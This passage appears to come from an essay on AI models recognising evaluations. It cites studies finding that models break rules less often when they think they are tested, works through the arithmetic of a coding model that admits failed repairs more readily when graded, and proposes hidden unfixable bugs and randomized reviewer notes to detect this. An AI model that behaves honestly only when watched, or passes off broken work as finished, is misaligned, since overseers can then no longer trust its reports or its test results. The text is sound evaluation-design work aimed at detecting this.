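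Children learned from the board's red and green sides to ask for the tablet only when asking would work. A model that can recognise grading could similarly learn to work carefully only when it is being graded.

By 2025, models could to some extent tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling test conversations from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Recognising a test also affects how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were being tested. The models secretly broke rules less often when they thought they were being tested. Models have become much more capable since then, so developers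 shouldn't assume that theirs will fail to recognise a test.

Suppose the coding model admits a failed repair 98% of the time when it detects grading and 80% of the time otherwise. If it detects 70% of graded tests, they will show a rate of

0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% = 92.6%.

If the model mistakes one ordinary job in ten for a test, its honesty rate in ordinary use is only 81.8%, almost 11 points lower than on the graded tests.

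The neuroscientist recommends mixing rewarded and unrewarded training at unpredictable times. That can help with a dog, but a language model doesn't learn from attempts left out of the update, so adding ungraded attempts won't make the coding model behave better when it isn't graded. The developers instead have to make the graded attempts look like ordinary work.

Unannounced tests can then measure how much the model still seeks approval. The developers could hide some unfixable bugs among the model's normal jobs and count how often it passes off a broken repair as finished. A repair to one of these bugs can look finished but can't work, whereas an ordinary successful repair does both. The developers must keep the results out of training. If they use the results to choose between versions of the model, they are again selecting for whatever does well on the test, and will need new bugs.

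A useful check would be to add a note to a random half of the jobs saying that a reviewer will grade the work. If the model admits failure more often with the note, its honesty depends partly on the prospect of being graded. If the note makes no difference, the model may be honest either way, or it may treat every job as a test.

The developers could use the same bugs to run the missing experiment on timing. They would train copies of one model, rewarding all of them for repairs that pass the tests. One copy would never receive approval for its plans, and the others would receive it until early in training, until late in training, or throughout. The developers would then compare how often each copy hides a failure. If a copy hides no failures across 300 hidden bugs, they can be 95% confident that it hides failures on fewer than about 1% of bugs of that kind.
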